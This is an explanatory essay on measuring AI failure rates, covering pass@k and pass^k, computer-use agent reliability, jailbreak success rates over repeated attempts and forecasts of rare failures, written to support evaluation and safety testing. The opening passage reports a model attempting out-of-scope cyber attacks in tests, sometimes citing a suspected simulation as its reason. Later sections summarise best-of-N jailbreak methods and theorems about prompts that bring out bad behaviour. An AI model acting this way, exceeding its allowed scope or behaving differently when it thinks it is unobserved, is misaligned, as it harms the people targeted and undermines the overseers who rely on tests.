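Changing the prompt distribution alone can greatly change the failure rate. On the ten scenarios that had most often provoked such behaviour in early testing, Astra attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs, or 52%. Souly and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the count fell to 4 of 49, about 8%. With the same safeguards switched off, the same model therefore had failure rates of 29%, 52% and 8% on different prompts.

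Comparing Astra with Sol avoids part of this problem, because a choice that inflates the rate for one model may also inflate it for the other, though perhaps not equally. Compared with the earlier models, Astra more often produced remarks that its surroundings might be simulated, sometimes as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the increase would carry over to real targets. They do not set a pass mark, but they conclude that the model may attempt harmful actions, which makes sandboxing and monitoring more important.

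The additive argument also fits this case poorly. The expected number of attacks in n such runs is still n times the average rate, but malicious code might reach nobody in one project and every dependent program in another.

### Users who need success every time

A company that handles thousands of requests can tolerate some failures more easily than someone who gives an agent the same task every morning. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, which covers agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They argue that one success in several attempts is not enough in fields such as medical software, and they define reliability as the probability that all repeated runs of the same task succeed.

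Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, while pass@k is the probability that at least one does. For one task with acceptance probability a and independent attempts, pass^k = a^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − a)^k. A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimator for pass@k in 2021, and Yao and colleagues introduced the one for pass^k with τ-bench.

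Systems with the same average pass rate can differ in both pass^k and pass@k. As Systems A and B showed, pass^k for a given average is lowest when every task has the same acceptance probability, and it then equals the k-th power of the average. It cannot exceed the average, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power cannot increase it. With an average of 80%, pass^8 can lie anywhere from 16.8%, when the agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, to 80%, when it always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Pass@8 ranges from 80% in the second case to 99.9997% in the first.

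Supporters of the average can reasonably reply that pass^k discards information about harm. It counts one failure in eight attempts the same as eight failures, even though a user who loses ten minutes to each failure would lose ten minutes in the first case and 80 in the second. Pass^k is the better measure only when the first failure ruins the whole series, such as when a payroll has to be right every month or a single error would make the user give up on the agent.

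### Estimating pass^k from ten runs

To estimate these quantities, a tester runs a task n times, counts c successes, and considers every possible group of k runs. The estimate of pass@k is the share of groups with at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the share with nothing but successes:

pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, which is zero when k is larger than n. Each group is a set of k independent runs, so the estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole test, the estimates average out to the true values.

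Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and the tester wants to estimate pass^8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one of these groups contains eight successes, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would instead give 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

The two results differ because the simple method in effect draws eight runs from the ten with replacement. It can use the same success several times, so each draw has an 80% chance of success. The unbiased method uses each run at most once. Each success leaves fewer to draw, so the chance of another falls from 8/10 to 7/9 and so on down to 1/3, and the product of these eight chances is 1/45.

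The simple method overestimates pass^8 on average, as Milletarì and Kundu point out. If chance makes the observed rate slightly too high, its eighth power rises by more than it would fall if the rate were too low by the same amount. The table shows the possible results for an agent whose true acceptance probability is 0.8 and whose true pass^8 is therefore 16.8%.

| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate | Simple estimate |
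|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |

Over all these outcomes, the unbiased estimate averages 16.8% and the simple one 28.7%. But in the most likely outcome, eight successes, the simple estimate is exactly right and the unbiased one is far too low. The unbiased estimate is still correct on average because it is too high in other tests, especially when all ten runs succeed and it gives 100%.

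Both estimates are very noisy, with standard deviations of 30 percentage points for the unbiased one and 29 for the simple one. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact variance for the unbiased estimate:

Σ [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (a^(2k − r) − a^(2k)), with r running from 1 to k.

The part in square brackets is the chance that two randomly chosen groups of k runs have exactly r runs in common. The more runs the groups share, the less their results can differ and the less averaging over groups helps. Any two groups of eight from ten runs share at least six, so the 45 groups provide little more evidence than a single group.

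Ten runs of a single task therefore give a very imprecise estimate of pass^8. Averaging over 400 such tasks would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.5 points with either method, because random errors on different tasks mostly cancel. The simple method would still be biased, giving about 28.7% on average when the true value is 16.8%. Running each task more often reduces the bias as well as the random error. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the unbiased method gives 15.6% and the simple method 16.8%.

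### How reliable computer-use agents are

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of office, web and operating-system tasks. The table gives their results for three strong models, all of which now have successors. The last column is the cube of the average, which would be the share of tasks with three successes if every task were equally hard.

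| Model | Average success | All three runs succeed | Cube of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

For every model, the share of tasks with three successes is well above the cube of its pass rate. The failures must therefore be clustered, so that each agent nearly always succeeds on many tasks and rarely succeeds on others. In a longer series of ten runs per task, the agent using GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, then, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a customer could see it succeed and later fail at the same task.

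The last column also applies to a user who brings different tasks. If three tasks are drawn at random from the benchmark, the GPT-5 agent has about a 19% chance of completing them all, and this figure depends only on its average pass rate. The 45% is its chance of succeeding all three times when someone repeats one random task. So the average pass rate is enough to calculate the chance of success every time when the tasks vary, but pass^k is needed when the same task repeats. For a user with varied tasks, a high pass^k can overstate the chance of success every time.

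Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also investigated why runs of the same task end differently. Random sampling is an obvious possible cause, so they set the temperature to 0 for three smaller models and ran them so that other requests on the same server would not affect the result. The share of tasks with three successes rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. None of the three became fully consistent. Giving each agent a fixed plan for every run brought Qwen back to 21.9% but added little for OpenCUA, and UI-TARS-1.5 dropped to 16.9%.

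Unclear instructions mattered more for GPT-5. The researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the benchmark's judge would check, without giving away how to do the work. The share of tasks with three successes rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude. Kimi gained less, from 35.7% to 38.2%. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from a mismatch between the prompt and the judge. An agent can interpret an ambiguous request in two reasonable ways on two runs, but the judge accepts only one. Rewriting the request fixes this in a benchmark, but a real user may not know in advance which details to spell out.

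### Attempts that share a hidden condition

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that attempts at a task are independent. Milletarì and Kundu's framework makes the same assumption, so two runs of the same task tend to agree only because they have the same success probability. In practice, attempts often share something else that affects the result, such as a slow website, an outdated file or a mistake in the test setup.

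An agent might book hotel rooms through a site that works well on 80% of days and is slow on the rest. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 on a good day and 0.4 on a slow one. The average success rate is 80%, but the results of eight attempts depend on when they take place.

| | Eight attempts on separate days | Eight attempts on one day |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1.6 | 1.6 |
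| All eight succeed | 16.8% | 34.5% |
| All eight fail | 0.00026% | 0.34% |

The expected number of failures is the same in both columns, so the additive argument still holds. But the chance that all eight attempts fail is about 1,300 times higher if they happen on one day. A company that retries a failed booking straight away therefore gets much less protection than the pass@k formula implies. Days have the same effect here as tasks did earlier, because averaging a^8 over good and bad days gives a higher value than raising the average of a to the eighth power.

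Dependence can also work the other way. An agent that keeps notes on why it failed may do better on its next attempt, in which case retries help more than the formula predicts. A successful booking may take the last room and cause the next attempt to fail.

A tester who makes every run on one day will measure a success rate near 90% or near 40%, and more runs that day only make the wrong figure more precise. A tester who knows about the condition can vary it across runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues varied the appearance of the computer's desktop, making cosmetic changes that should not have affected the tasks. They kept one run with the original appearance and made two with altered ones. Claude's share of tasks completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Its average success rate also fell, from 70.2% to 67.5%, which accounts for part of the drop. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4%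 to 41.6%, a change that was not statistically significant, and Kimi's hardly changed.

Sometimes all the runs share a mistake that the testers discover only later. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reports tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has no planted route for an attacker. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But a configuration error had given the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended.

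Those 23 successes are strong evidence about what the two models can do from that starting point, but much weaker evidence about an attack from outside the network. Another hundred runs with the same error would not have changed that. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network in a future version.

Twelve successes in 12 runs do not prove that a model always succeeds, even from the starting point used. The pass^12 estimate is 100%, and the usual formula gives it a standard error of zero, but Milletarì and Kundu warn against reading such a zero as certainty. A model with an acceptance probability of 0.9 would succeed in all 12 runs in about 28% of such tests.

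### When one success is enough

Pass@k suits programming because an automatic test can pick out a successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm. If the test is accurate, a programmer who asks for ten versions of a function gets a working one with probability pass@10. Pass@k is then the average pass rate of a larger system made up of the model, the test and up to k attempts.

Without such a test, the user has to pick an attempt at random and succeeds with probability a. A model with an acceptance probability of 0.2 on a task has a pass@10 of 89%, but a user who picks one of its ten answers at random gets a correct one only 20% of the time.

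Failed attempts also have to be disposable, like a draft function that can be deleted. An email sent to the wrong customer can't be taken back. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds makes (1 − a)/a failed attempts on average for each success, assuming independent attempts. At a = 0.2, it sends an average of four wrong emails for every right one, and under the additive argument, the harm of all four counts.

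Retries in the same setting can also achieve less than the formula predicts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry a failed OSWorld task up to five times, telling them only that the attempt had failed. Average success rose from 57.6% to 64.5% for GPT-5, from 70.2% to 73.2% for Claude and from 50.8% to 62.3% for Kimi. When a simulated user also explained how the agent's work differed from the expected result, the rates were 73.0%, 77.4% and 72.7%, respectively. GPT-5 did better with one attempt at a clearly worded task (68.1%) than with up to five retries and no explanation (64.5%). The benchmark's own judge determined when an attempt had failed, an advantage that real users often lack.

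A large k can also make weak systems look strong. Random guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options gives a pass@10 of 94%. A model sampled by temperature alone gives every correct answer within the length limit a positive probability, so its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows on any task with such an answer.

Repeated attempts can also help people who want a system to fail. Someone trying to extract a forbidden answer can often recognise it when it appears and ignore the earlier refusals, so evaluators of attacks use the same calculation with a harmful output in place of a successful one.

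## The view that the worst prompt decides

An average pass rate weights each prompt by how often ordinary users send it, but someone who wants a harmful answer chooses the prompt and tries again after a refusal. The risk they pose depends on how often the system fails on the worst prompts they can find and on how many times they can try.

Suppose a chatbot receives ten million requests a day, and one of them is a prompt that always produces instructions for a poison. If the chatbot never fails otherwise, its average failure probability is one in ten million. If someone then posts the prompt online and 5,000 people submit it the next day, there will be about 5,000 failures that day, although the model and the judge haven't changed. The post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* lists "You're being optimized against" among the reasons to assume the worst case. Its example is an AI system looking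 for a harmful plan that ten human reviewers will miss, but the reasoning also applies to people looking for prompts that make a chatbot fail.

### Worst-prompt acceptance

For a stated set Q of prompts, worst-prompt acceptance is the lowest acceptance probability in the set:

a_min(Q) = the minimum of a(i) over all prompts i in Q.

If an attacker makes N independent attempts with prompts from Q, the probability that every output is accepted is at least a_min(Q)^N. This holds even if the attacker switches prompts after each refusal, because every prompt in Q yields an accepted output with probability at least a_min(Q). The rule therefore gives a guarantee that an average cannot, without assuming which prompts people will send.

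The guarantee weakens as the number of attempts, N, grows. If the system's output on the worst prompt is acceptable 99% of the time, the chance of seeing no failure is at least 99% for one attempt but may be as low as 37% for 100. An evaluator therefore has to state the number of attempts as well as the set of prompts.

The rule is nearly useless if the evaluator leaves the set of prompts open. If the judge rejects every output that contains an insult, a user can type an insult and ask the model to repeat it, and a(i) for that prompt may be close to zero even if the system is otherwise excellent. Adding prompts to the set can lower the minimum but never raise it. An evaluator might limit the set to the requests in a published benchmark, all prompts that a particular attack method can produce, or, with no attacker in mind, ordinary rewordings of one question.

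### What an average rules out

A low average failure probability does limit how many prompts can be bad. If a share s of prompts fail with probability t or more, those prompts alone contribute at least s × t to the average. So s can be at most the average divided by t, a result known as Markov's inequality:

probability under D that f(i) ≥ t ≤ E[f(i)] / t.

Systems A and B both had an average failure probability of 0.0059. With that average, at most 1.18% of a system's prompts (0.0059 / 0.5) can fail half the time or more, and at most 0.59% can fail every time. System A is close to the first limit, since 1% of its prompts fail exactly half the time.

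The same reasoning gives a limit for a single prompt, f(i) ≤ E[f(i)] / D(i), where D(i) is the probability of that prompt under the prompt distribution. A system with 100 equally likely prompts and this average cannot fail more than 59% of the time on any of them. With a million equally likely prompts, the limit is 5,900, which rules out nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. As many as 5,900 of those prompts could fail every time. Attackers often send strings that ordinary users would never type. These strings have practically zero probability under D, so the average doesn't limit how often the system fails on them.

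### Low stakes and high stakes

Even when a system faces attackers, its worst prompt need not decide the verdict. Suppose a shop's chatbot should offer a £5 voucher only to customers with a complaint. Someone finds a prompt that always produces the voucher, and 200 people use it before the shop fixes the fault that evening, having lost £1,000. The chatbot's failure probability on that prompt was 100%, but the shop may reasonably care only about its average losses over the year.

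Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this distinction precise in the post *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Only the system's average behaviour then matters, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano contrasts this with handling catastrophes, a problem he says he does not yet know how to formulate as cleanly.

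His formal version has four parts. The system makes T decisions in sequence. The number ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from its results. The goal is a total outcome within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

of what a system with the right aims would achieve. The product ρk is roughly the damage that can occur before retraining takes effect. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the permitted loss per decision shrinks over time. If ρ is ten minutes of someone's work and k is 100, the permitted loss is about one minute per decision after a million decisions and six seconds after 100 million, ignoring the constant.

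This answers one objection to pass rates, that they hold only for the prompt distribution used to measure them. In a low-stakes setting, the system may do badly for a while when users change their prompts, but retraining on the new prompts corrects it before the losses become large. Christiano concedes that the proof of a bound on these losses covers only convex problems, in which gradual improvement cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. He expects a similar bound to hold in practice and says that the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this.

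The distinction depends on the size of ρk, and attackers can increase both factors by choosing the most damaging failures and producing many of them before anyone responds. For the voucher, even 200 failures cost little. For instructions that help someone make a weapon, a single failure may cause irreversible harm, so retraining afterwards does not help. Christiano's definition also excludes AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people, because retraining would come too late.

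Total risk can be high even when stakes are low in this sense. Christiano describes a world in which every large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still make that world much worse if people did not understand the steps. An average pass rate would reveal the harm only if the judge could recognise what was wrong with each step.

### A theorem about misleading prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt makes even a very rare behaviour typical. Under those assumptions, a developer cannot make failures so rare that no prompt brings them out, even where stakes are high.

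They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. Their theorem needs three assumptions:

1. The probabilities that the model gives to texts are a mixture, P = w × P₋ + (1 − w) × P₊, of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊. The weight w can be tiny but must be above zero.
2. The bad component stays bad. Whatever the prompt, its next sentence has an expected score of at most γ, a number below zero.
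3. The components remain distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each further sentence is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than a fixed amount d on a logarithmic scale.

For any small number ε, there is then a prompt of about

(1/d) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model's next sentence has an expected score below γ + ε.

The proof resembles the way a reader guesses an author from a text. Before any prompt, the odds that the model behaves like P₋ are w to 1 − w. A prompt s multiplies these odds by P₋(s) / P₊(s), and each sentence typical of the bad component contributes a factor of about e^d. If w is one in a million and d = 5, the odds in favour of the bad component are about 3 to 1 after three such sentences and about 485 to 1 after four. If the behaviour were a thousand times rarer, the prompt would need to be only 1.4 sentences longer.

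Choosing the best of n sampled answers does not remove the problem either. Wolf and colleagues show that it adds (log n)/d sentences to the prompt, or about 1.4 sentences for 1,000 answers when d = 5. This result does not apply to the filter with a fallback described earlier, because that filter can reject all n answers and return something else.

The paper's summary states that prompts can trigger any behaviour that has a nonzero probability "within the limits of this framework". That qualification matters because a nonzero probability is not enough by itself. A model that inserted an insult into one sentence in a million, regardless of what came before, would sometimes be rude, but no prompt could make it ruder. The theorem does not apply to such a model because it has no component that stays rude. The conclusion therefore depends on whether real models contain something like a persistent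 bad character that the right text can bring out.

Wolf and colleagues offer some evidence that they do. Since nobody can extract the true components from a model, the researchers trained a version of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, to show negative behaviour and used it as a stand-in for P₋. Text from this version turned the original chat model's behaviour negative within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts, and a protective instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. But they tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration, for which they had labelled statements, and the result may not carry over to detailed dangerous instructions. The stand-in was also trained separately, so it may not resemble any component of the original model.

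Another limitation is that the theorem covers only the next sentence. An attacker usually wants a complete and correct answer, so one bad sentence may be of little use. Wolf and colleagues suggest scoring paragraphs instead, with different values for w and d. If γ is only slightly negative, the theorem also allows the model to behave well almost half the time.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They treat outputs as longer pieces of text, which avoids the single-sentence problem. They divide each prompt into a concept, such as how to make a cake, and a query that asks about it, and let the attacker change only the query. They argue that safety training cannot prevent such attacks, assuming that harmful answers remain possible outputs after training. This is plausible, since softmax gives every string some probability,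 but a remaining answer may be too improbable to matter. Neither paper shows how bad a particular model's worst prompt is, so evaluators have to measure it.

### The success rate at N attempts

Evaluators usually measure this with a set of harmful requests and an attack method that turns each request into prompts. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a given request yields an output the judge counts as harmful. If the method sends a different prompt each time, p is the failure probability averaged over the method's prompts. The attack success rate at N is then pass@k for N independent attempts, with a harmful output as the success:

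ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N],

where E is the average over requests.

ASR@N is less strict than worst-prompt acceptance because it averages over requests. As N grows, though, it approaches the share of requests for which the method can succeed. A request with a 0.01 chance of success per attempt counts as 0.01 in the average at one attempt and 0.99995 at 1,000.

The shape of the curve between these points depends on how p varies across requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. It has two positive parameters, α and β, and its mean is α / (α + β). The average then has an exact form:

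E[(1 − p)^N] = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier attempts on that request failed. The factors rise towards 1, because a request that has withstood many attempts is probably one with a small p. For large N the product is close to C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. So

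ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α).

The table compares the result for α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, with the result for a system that has the same average p, but with no variation between requests.

| Attempts per request | p follows the Beta distribution | p = 9.1% for every request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
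| 1,000 | 89.4% | over 99.99% |

Variation between requests slows the rise. With α = 0.4, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the remaining requests unbroken. With a smaller α, more requests have a p near zero and the rise is slower still. (One passage in the paper states the opposite, but this contradicts its own formula.)

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Making 1,000 attempts at every request takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues built a method called SABER to predict the result from fewer. The simple method described for pass^k, which puts each observed success rate straight into the formula, is inaccurate when harmful outputs are rare. A request with p = 0.005 has a 61% chance of producing no harmful output in 100 attempts. The simple method would then set p to zero and predict that the request never produces one, although the chance of at least one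 in 1,000 attempts is 99.3%.

SABER instead fits α and β to the success counts of all requests together, so the spread of the whole set helps to show how many apparently safe requests have a small positive p. The main version then extends the observed rate at n attempts:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

In the example above, the observed rate of 73.6% at 100 attempts gives a prediction of 89.5% at 1,000, close to the exact 89.4%.

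Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with every combination of three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. Its largest error was about six points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. The prediction was too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in two, so a developer who relies on it would probably underestimate the risk slightly.

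The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For a 95% rate, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

These tests covered two models that newer ones have since replaced, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and stopped at 1,000 attempts. The fitted values hold only for one combination of attack, model, judge and requests. The Beta form also implies that ASR@N eventually reaches 100%, because it leaves no request with p exactly zero. This suits a model sampled by temperature alone, but if a filter blocks every harmful output for some requests, the true curve levels off below 100% and a long extrapolation would overstate the risk.

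### Rankings that change with more attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made such curves a standard part of attack research. According to Feng and colleagues, it found that log(−log(ASR@N)) is roughly linear in log N. When ASR@N is close to 1, this is nearly the same as the N^(−α) law. The Beta model therefore offers an explanation for a pattern that researchers first observed without one.

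In Feng and colleagues' own tests on GPT-4.1-mini, their attack succeeded less often than a rival attack on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests and the rival on 75%, according to the same judge.

The ranking of models can change too. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares one sampled output with 50 for each of 100 harmful requests. The table gives its results for one attack method on four small open models, two of which have special defences. The last column shows the rate that 50 outputs would give if every request had the same p.

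| Model | One output | 50 outputs | 50 outputs if all requests had the same p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 2% | 11% | 64% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 4% | 52% | 87% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one output per request and less safe with 50, although the second gap is only eight requests. The two defended models provide clearer evidence. They differ by two requests with one output, too few to distinguish them, and by 41 with 50. The failures of the model with Circuit Breakers must be concentrated on a few requests, while those of the other model are spread thinly over many.

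All four models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. But reversals can occur at any size because ASR@N, like pass@k, depends on how p varies between requests.

### Comparing like with like

If the number of attempts changes the result this much, two success rates are comparable only when they count attempts the same way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that published comparisons often break this rule. One study reported an 89% success rate for its new attack and 31% for an established one. For the new attack, it generated 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the response that a separate model scored highest was harmful. For the established attack, it judged only one response per request.

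A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. The difference between 89% and 31% could therefore come largely from how successes are counted. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

Another study had reported a success rate of 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on Llama 2 7B, with about 50 attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% without any special attack, by sending each original request 50 times at a high temperature. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain. Still, a new attack measured over many attempts should have to beat plain repetition over the same number of attempts.

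To make rates comparable, Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to state a threat model that specifies what counts as harmful, which goals attackers have, how common each goal is, and what resources and information attackers can use. Evaluators must also say how they combine the results of single attempts into one result for each request.

The choice of requests needs the same care. Among the 160 requests in the study with 17 methods, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. A few harmless requests would shift an average only slightly, but a single one could decide a worst-prompt verdict, because the system should answer it every time. Judge errors add to the problem, and *Position: LLM-Safety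 Evaluations Lack Robustness* lists language-model judges among several sources of noise in attack studies.

### What a search can establish

Critics of the worst-prompt rule object that nobody can measure the worst prompt's failure probability. A search that finds a prompt with a failure probability of 40% shows only that the worst one is at least that bad, and a search that finds no failures may have missed the worst prompt. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly enough.

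The result also depends on the searcher's skill and budget. Beyer and colleagues raised the success rates of existing attacks by up to 37 percentage points, with the same total computation, by shifting some of it from improving prompts to sampling outputs. A developer who had relied on the earlier version of such an attack would have overestimated the model's safety by up to that much.

Even the lower bound holds only if the tester runs the worst prompt again and uses only the new outputs, because picking the worst result from many small samples exaggerates the failure probability. Suppose 100 prompts all have a true failure probability of 5%, and a tester runs each one ten times. There is a 69% chance that at least one prompt fails three or more times, which would suggest a failure probability of 30% or higher.

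Supporters of the rule can reply that evaluators can fix the search budget and report it. The verdict then concerns what an attacker achieved with a given method and budget, and anyone can repeat the test on another system. Beyer and colleagues do this by measuring the computation used both to find prompts and to sample outputs. When they compare models of different sizes, they adjust the budget for the number of parameters, so that a small model does not look worse merely because each attempt on it takes less computation.

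A fixed budget makes comparisons fair, but the result is still only a lower bound. If one model withstands 1,000 attempts per request and another fails after 20, a buyer has good reason to prefer the first against attackers who use that method, but still does not know what a better method would achieve. SABER can extend the results to more attempts, but a new attack has its own α and β, which cannot be estimated from data on the old one.

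## The view that rare failures at the scale of use decide

Ordinary users, as well as attackers, bring out rare failures when there are enough of them. A system that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each request and handles a million requests a day will fail once a day on average. A tester who checks 10,000 outputs before release has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and so may give a perfect score to a system that then fails about 365 times in its first year.

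Supporters of this view conclude that a verdict has to state the volume of use. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about events that testers have almost no chance of observing.

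On this view, a system's acceptable failure probability depends on how widely people use it. If a developer accepts at most a 10% chance of any failure in a year, the average failure probability per request can be about one in 3.5 million at 1,000 requests a day, but only about one in 3.5 billion at a million requests a day. The same model can therefore be acceptable for a small pilot but not for a public release.

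One objection is that benefits also grow with use. If an assistant saves each user five minutes and one request in a million loses somebody a day's work, the ratio of benefit to harm is the same at any volume, and the average pass rate is enough to judge the assistant. Volume changes the verdict only when the total harm is more than the sum of the individual harms, so the argument from scale is strong for weapons instructions and much weaker for faulty invoices.

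### Three measures of risk in use

Jones and colleagues define three measures for a system that receives n prompts drawn from the distribution D. The table applies them to two hypothetical systems with a million prompts each. The first system fails with probability one in a million on every prompt. The second fails 90% of the time on one prompt and never on the others.

| Measure | Formula | Failures spread evenly | Failures on one prompt |
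|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | highest f(i) among the n prompts | 0.0001% | 90% |
| Behaviour frequency | probability under D that f(i) > τ, here with τ = 0.5 | 0 | one in a million |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(n)) | 63% | 90% |

Worst-query risk suits harms that grow once somebody finds the most effective prompt, because that person can reuse or publish it. Aggregate risk suits harms that need only one output, such as a command that deletes a company's records. Aggregate risk can be high even when no prompt is dangerous by itself, as the column for evenly spread failures shows and as Jones and colleagues found in their experiments.

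Behaviour frequency suits harms that arise when the system fails routinely on the same input. A business that sets up an assistant usually writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to every conversation. If that instruction makes a harmful action likely, it exposes all of the business's customers to that risk, so a developer would want to know what share of system prompts do this.

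All three measures depend on the few prompts with the highest failure probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore define Q(n) as the failure probability that only one prompt in n reaches:

probability under D that f(i) ≥ Q(n) = 1/n.

Q(n) is the forecast of worst-query risk in n uses. The behaviour frequency is 1/n′, where n′ is the number of uses at which Q(n′) equals the threshold τ. To estimate aggregate risk, a program simulates n uses. It takes most failure probabilities from the test results and the highest ones, which are the rarest, from the forecast.

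### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest prompts

A test of 1,000 prompts can give a rough value for Q(100) but cannot measure Q(100,000), because it probably contains no prompt that extreme. Jones and colleagues forecast the missing values in five steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability f(i) of each of the m test prompts. This is informative even if the model never fails during the test, because a prompt with a failure probability of 0.001 is closer to causing trouble than one with 10⁻⁹.
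2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ(i) = −log(−log f(i)), using natural logarithms. The score rises with the failure probability and spreads very small probabilities over a manageable range.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each one, the share S of all prompts that score higher. This share is called the survival probability. For the r-th highest score, the usual estimate is r/(m + 1).
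4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores.
5. For n uses, set S = 1/n and solve for the score, ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Converting it back gives the forecast, Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in large samples. Just as averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve, the largest of many measurements tends, under fairly general conditions, to follow one of three standard distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high level falls by roughly the same factor with every equal step upwards. If each step leaves a tenth of the prompts, for example, the logarithm of the share drops by the same amount each time, which makes a straight line.

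The theory does not determine which of the three shapes applies to a language model. Jones and colleagues suggest the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text) falls predictably with more computation. Searching through more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so −log f for the worst prompt might fall in a similar way. The analogy is a reason to try fitting a line, though it doesn't prove that one will fit.

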